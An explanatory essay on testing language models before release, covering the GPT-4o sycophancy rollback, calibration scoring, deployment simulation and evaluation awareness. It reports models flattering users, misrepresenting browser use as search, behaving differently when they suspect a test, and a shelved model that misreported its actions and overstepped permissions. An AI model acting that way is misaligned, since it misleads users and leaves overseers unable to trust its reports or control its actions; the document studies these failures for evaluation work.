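OpenAI had to withdraw one of those updates even though it had passed its tests. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributes the failure to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, describes the training and the tests.

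OpenAI trained GPT-4o with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

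The reweighting formula shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.6 points below a balanced one, and each of two changes to the reward raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.2 points lower, and if λ is 0.1, training reduces its odds by a factor of 7.4. With both changes, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training increases its odds by the same factor. A developer who tested each change separately would see sycophancy fall both times.

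Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

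No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the release process. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while those for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. The testers were uneasy about the update but its numbers were good, and OpenAI chose to launch it.

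The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training that raises them also tends to improve the test result, whether the answers are better or only more pleasing. End-of-conversation ratings hid the same kind of difference between the shopping assistants in *RLHS*. Testing the SFT checkpoint wouldn't have helped much either, because if OpenAI is right about the cause, most of the change came from rewards that apply only after SFT.

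By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The system prompt belongs in the test because changing it altered the model's behaviour without any training.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try early versions and announce even subtle updates. In the first account, it said it would change its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more. The case shows how the tests failed, but neither account gives the rate of sycophancy before or after the update, so they don't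 show how large the change was.

### A test for each failure

OpenAI's tests covered many subjects but not the fault that mattered, so a developer needs a list of faults and a separate measurement for each. In the table below, the comparison with the SFT checkpoint shows whether the later stages made a fault worse. The developer should also run each test on the previous release to see whether the update will leave users worse off.

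| Failure | Earliest stage at which it can show | Test | Comparison | Misleading metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length inflation | SFT, if the examples are long | Everyday requests, some with a word limit | Length and length-controlled win rate against the SFT checkpoint | Raw win rate |
| Overconfidence | SFT, or pretraining for short answers | Questions with known answers, with "I don't know" allowed | Share of confident answers that are wrong, at the threshold the product uses | Accuracy, or ECE alone |
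| Sycophancy | Pretraining | Objections with and without a wrong answer, stated opinions, personal advice | The same conversation with a neutral remark from the user | User ratings straight after the conversation |
| Persuasive errors | SFT | People with limited time judge answers that the developer has already checked | False approval rate against the SFT checkpoint | Overall approval |
| Loss of diversity | SFT | Many answers to each of many open-ended prompts | Number of different good answers in samples of equal size | A diversity score that also counts wrong answers |
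| Faults inherited from SFT | SFT | Obscure facts, loop counts, rephrased prompts | Errors per answer given, with refusals counted separately | Training loss, or ratings of style |

The second column gives the earliest stage at which a tester could see each fault. A fault may be visible well before it reaches its full size, as Olmo 3's sycophancy under bare objections was.

The tester should measure diversity separately from reliability, because a single score would hide a change in one of them. Suppose 12 of the SFT model's 20 answers to a request for a science project are workable and contain eight different ideas, while 19 of the released model's 20 answers are workable but contain only three. The released model is more reliable but less varied. To compare diversity, the tester should first remove the bad answers and then compare equal numbers of good ones, say 12 from each model, because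 a larger sample will usually contain more ideas.

To find faults that persist from SFT, a tester needs prompts that resemble the training data and prompts that don't. If an SFT dataset pairs formal wording with code, the tester can ask the same non-coding question in formal and casual language and count how often code appears. The tester should repeat the comparison after every later stage, because each stage can strengthen or weaken the effect.

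### Scoring confidence and doubt

Most public test results omit calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3. All nine have results on dozens of benchmarks, but none has calibration results. Adding them would often be easy, because a calibration score needs only a confidence value and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, and many benchmarks already allow both. Calibration is harder to measure for long, open-ended answers, because researchers still disagree about how to define correctness and confidence for them.

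ECE shouldn't stand alone, because a model can reach zero by stating its overall accuracy every time. The Brier score doesn't have this weakness. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. The first gives 70% confidence on every question. The second gives 95% on half the questions and 45% on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Both have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.15. The second model has the better (lower) score, and only its confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

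A benchmark can also penalise overconfidence directly. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount, Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues suggested penalising confident errors more than abstentions.

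One way to do this is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model that is only 50% sure loses a point on average by answering. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to a threshold of zero, where even a 1% guess is worth making.

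The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the model that learned to say "I don't know" answered a little over half the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its ordinary accuracy was therefore about 33%, compared with 43% for the model that always answered. With $t$ at 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the model that always answered scores −14 per 100 questions and the one that sometimes abstained scores about +12.

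The prompt should state the penalty, because otherwise the test partly measures whether a model guesses the scoring rule. Testers should also report how many questions the model answered, because a model that declines them all is useless but still scores zero, which is higher than −14.

### Human evaluation against verified answers

To test for persuasive errors, the developer needs to know which answers are right before evaluators see them. Suitable tasks include mathematics problems with known results, programming tasks with thorough tests, and questions about long documents whose answers a specialist has confirmed. Evaluators should have the same documents and about as much time as a real user would, and they shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. Some of the answers they see must be right, or they will soon learn to reject everything.

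The developer should report the false approval rate on questions that both models got wrong, and also the number of wrong answers that evaluators accept per hundred questions. Both measures are needed because a more accurate model can do worse on the first and better on the second.

This kind of test takes a lot of evaluators' time. Suppose they judge 300 wrong answers from each of two models, mixed with an equal number of right ones. This would take 60 hours at three minutes per answer, or 200 hours at the ten minutes Wen and colleagues allowed for programs. With 300 independent verdicts on wrong answers per model, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approval from 40% to about 51%. It would miss many smaller increases, and even more if a few evaluators supply most of the verdicts.

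### What a clean result rules out

A model can pass a test with no failures and still have a serious fault. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. With a 1% failure rate and 300 trials, this is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A model with no failures in 300 trials could therefore still fail at a rate close to 1%, or about 10,000 times in a million conversations.

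If a model completes $n$ trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 such trials, the rate could still be up to 1,000 failures per million conversations, and after 30,000, up to 100. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault that affected one user in 100,000 would have reached 5,000 of them, and ruling out that rate would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

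Several common shortcuts raise the real limit. If the 300 trials consist of ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and the fault depends mainly on the prompt, the test is closer to 30 trials, and the failure rate could be as high as about 10%. If the automatic judge catches only 80% of failures, the 1% limit becomes 1.25%. The rule also applies only to conversations like those in the test, so a thousand arithmetic questions can't show how often the model fails when giving advice on a divorce.

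Comparing how often two models fail takes many more trials than finding a fault in one of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, a developer needs about 2,300 answers from each model, or fewer if the two models' results on the same prompts agree closely. Researchers often publish tests without such calculations. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

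### Replaying real conversations

Developers with a product already in use can draw test prompts from it. OpenAI described one such method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. The developer cuts off a recent conversation with the old model after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then count known faults, and a separate audit looks for new ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also run the same graders on real traffic after release and compare the results with the simulation's forecasts, which most testing does not do.

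In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The typical forecast of a misbehaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

The simulation was most useful where behaviour had changed. Among faults whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, was right in 7 of the same 13. Hard prompts can show whether a model can fail, but they are a poor sample of what users ask.

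The forecasts look less impressive against a simpler method. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared them with the assumption that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 faults and no better overall. Many rates had barely changed, which favours that assumption. But a developer can't know in advance which faults will stay the same, and the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 that changed substantially.

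The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Yet calculator hacking is also the method's main success, because an audit of simulated conversations would have found the fault in GPT-5.1 before release. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the production system perfectly.

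To test models that act as agents, OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had access to the original conversation, the code repository as it was at the time and a database of past tool responses. A second model then tried to tell simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one in 49.5% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the simulator lacked this information, the rate was 11.6%.

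Replay can miss some sycophancy because it tests only one reply at a time, and the user's earlier messages were reactions to the old model. In early experiments, OpenAI saw little benefit from simulating further turns. But its first explanation of the GPT-4o failure was that it had neglected how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, which a single replayed reply is unlikely to capture. Replay also can't measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

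Outside testers rarely have access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones. OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and got an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using recent private conversations. Public conversations therefore give results accurate enough to spot large changes.

### Models that suspect a test

Realistic traffic also makes a test harder to recognize. Many current models can tell when they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations, it classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, but nearly 100% of the conversations from traditional evaluations. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level in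 a few months.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation prompts but only 5% of real conversations, the measured misbehavior rate will be 2.8%, while the rate in real conversations will be 9.6%. Running more trials of the same kind would make the 2.8% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 9.6%.

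Recent evidence on the size and direction of the effect is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from one obviously artificial task.

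Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. When OpenAI agents met a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks, all six models studied handled it worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect. But telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose substantially worsened them.

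These findings may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment described what the benchmark measured, and that description, rather than the mention of a benchmark, may have changed Fable's behaviour. Either way, a tester can't assume that a model always looks safer when it suspects a test. It is better to run the same task with no mention of a test, with a mention alone and with a mention that states the test's purpose, and to report all three rates.

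Developers don't always estimate this effect. For its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the report gives almost no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

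Testers often judge whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this method may become less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. If a new model mentions tests less often, it may suspect them less, or its written reasoning may reveal less of what affects its behaviour.

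Good behaviour counts for less when a model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to still treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even if the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

### What developers do in 2026

OpenAI now describes tests at several points in a model's development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company describes full safety cases, like those in aviation, as a goal it has not reached. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and began monitoring everything the model does during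 internal use, including its written reasoning.

In 2025, OpenAI described a process in which it tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated that model for launch. This follows the rule of testing the final system, as long as nothing changes afterwards. If a candidate fails and the developer trains it further, the result is a new model, and the earlier test results may not hold for it.

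OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an incident that summer that made clear why several methods are needed. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

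Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company made the decision in September 2026 because of its test results. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that its honesty and its respect for permission had become worse. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision.

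In April 2025, OpenAI had launched a model despite a few testers' doubts because its general results were good. This time, the company gave more weight to poor results on specific faults than to better capabilities, as it had promised after the GPT-4o rollback. This is a single case, and OpenAI chose and graded its own tests. Outside scrutiny is only beginning. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's post-training evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

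Monitoring after release is still necessary because even a large test can't find the rarest faults. It works best when the developer has recorded a forecast for each fault and keeps the previous version ready. OpenAI needed about two days of real use to recognise the GPT-4o problem and another day to finish rolling back the update. Releasing an update to 1% of users first would expose fewer people while the developer waits for such evidence, but this works only if the monitoring measures more than whether users like the answers.

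### The cost of testing every stage

Testing every checkpoint takes computing time and attention, but catching a problem early can keep the rest of a training run from being wasted. Suppose the remaining stages cost $200,000 and an automated check costs $2,000. The check pays for itself if it lets the developer stop and repair more than one run in a hundred. Checks that use a program or a short list of known answers, such as counts of tokens, loops and confident errors, easily meet that standard. A 200-hour human evaluation usually won't, so it makes sense to save it for the SFT checkpoint and the release candidate.

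Testing intermediate models matters more when the developer's own staff use them. An agent with access to company systems can do damage before any public release, so there is a reason to test it before internal use, even if later training might fix any faults.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With 15 independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54% even if nothing has changed. The best-scoring checkpoint, by contrast, tends to look better than it is, because part of its high score is luck. The developer should therefore keep a separate set of prompts that plays no part in training or in choosing checkpoints, and use it only on the release candidate. If that candidate fails and goes back for more training, the developer should test the next one on new prompts.
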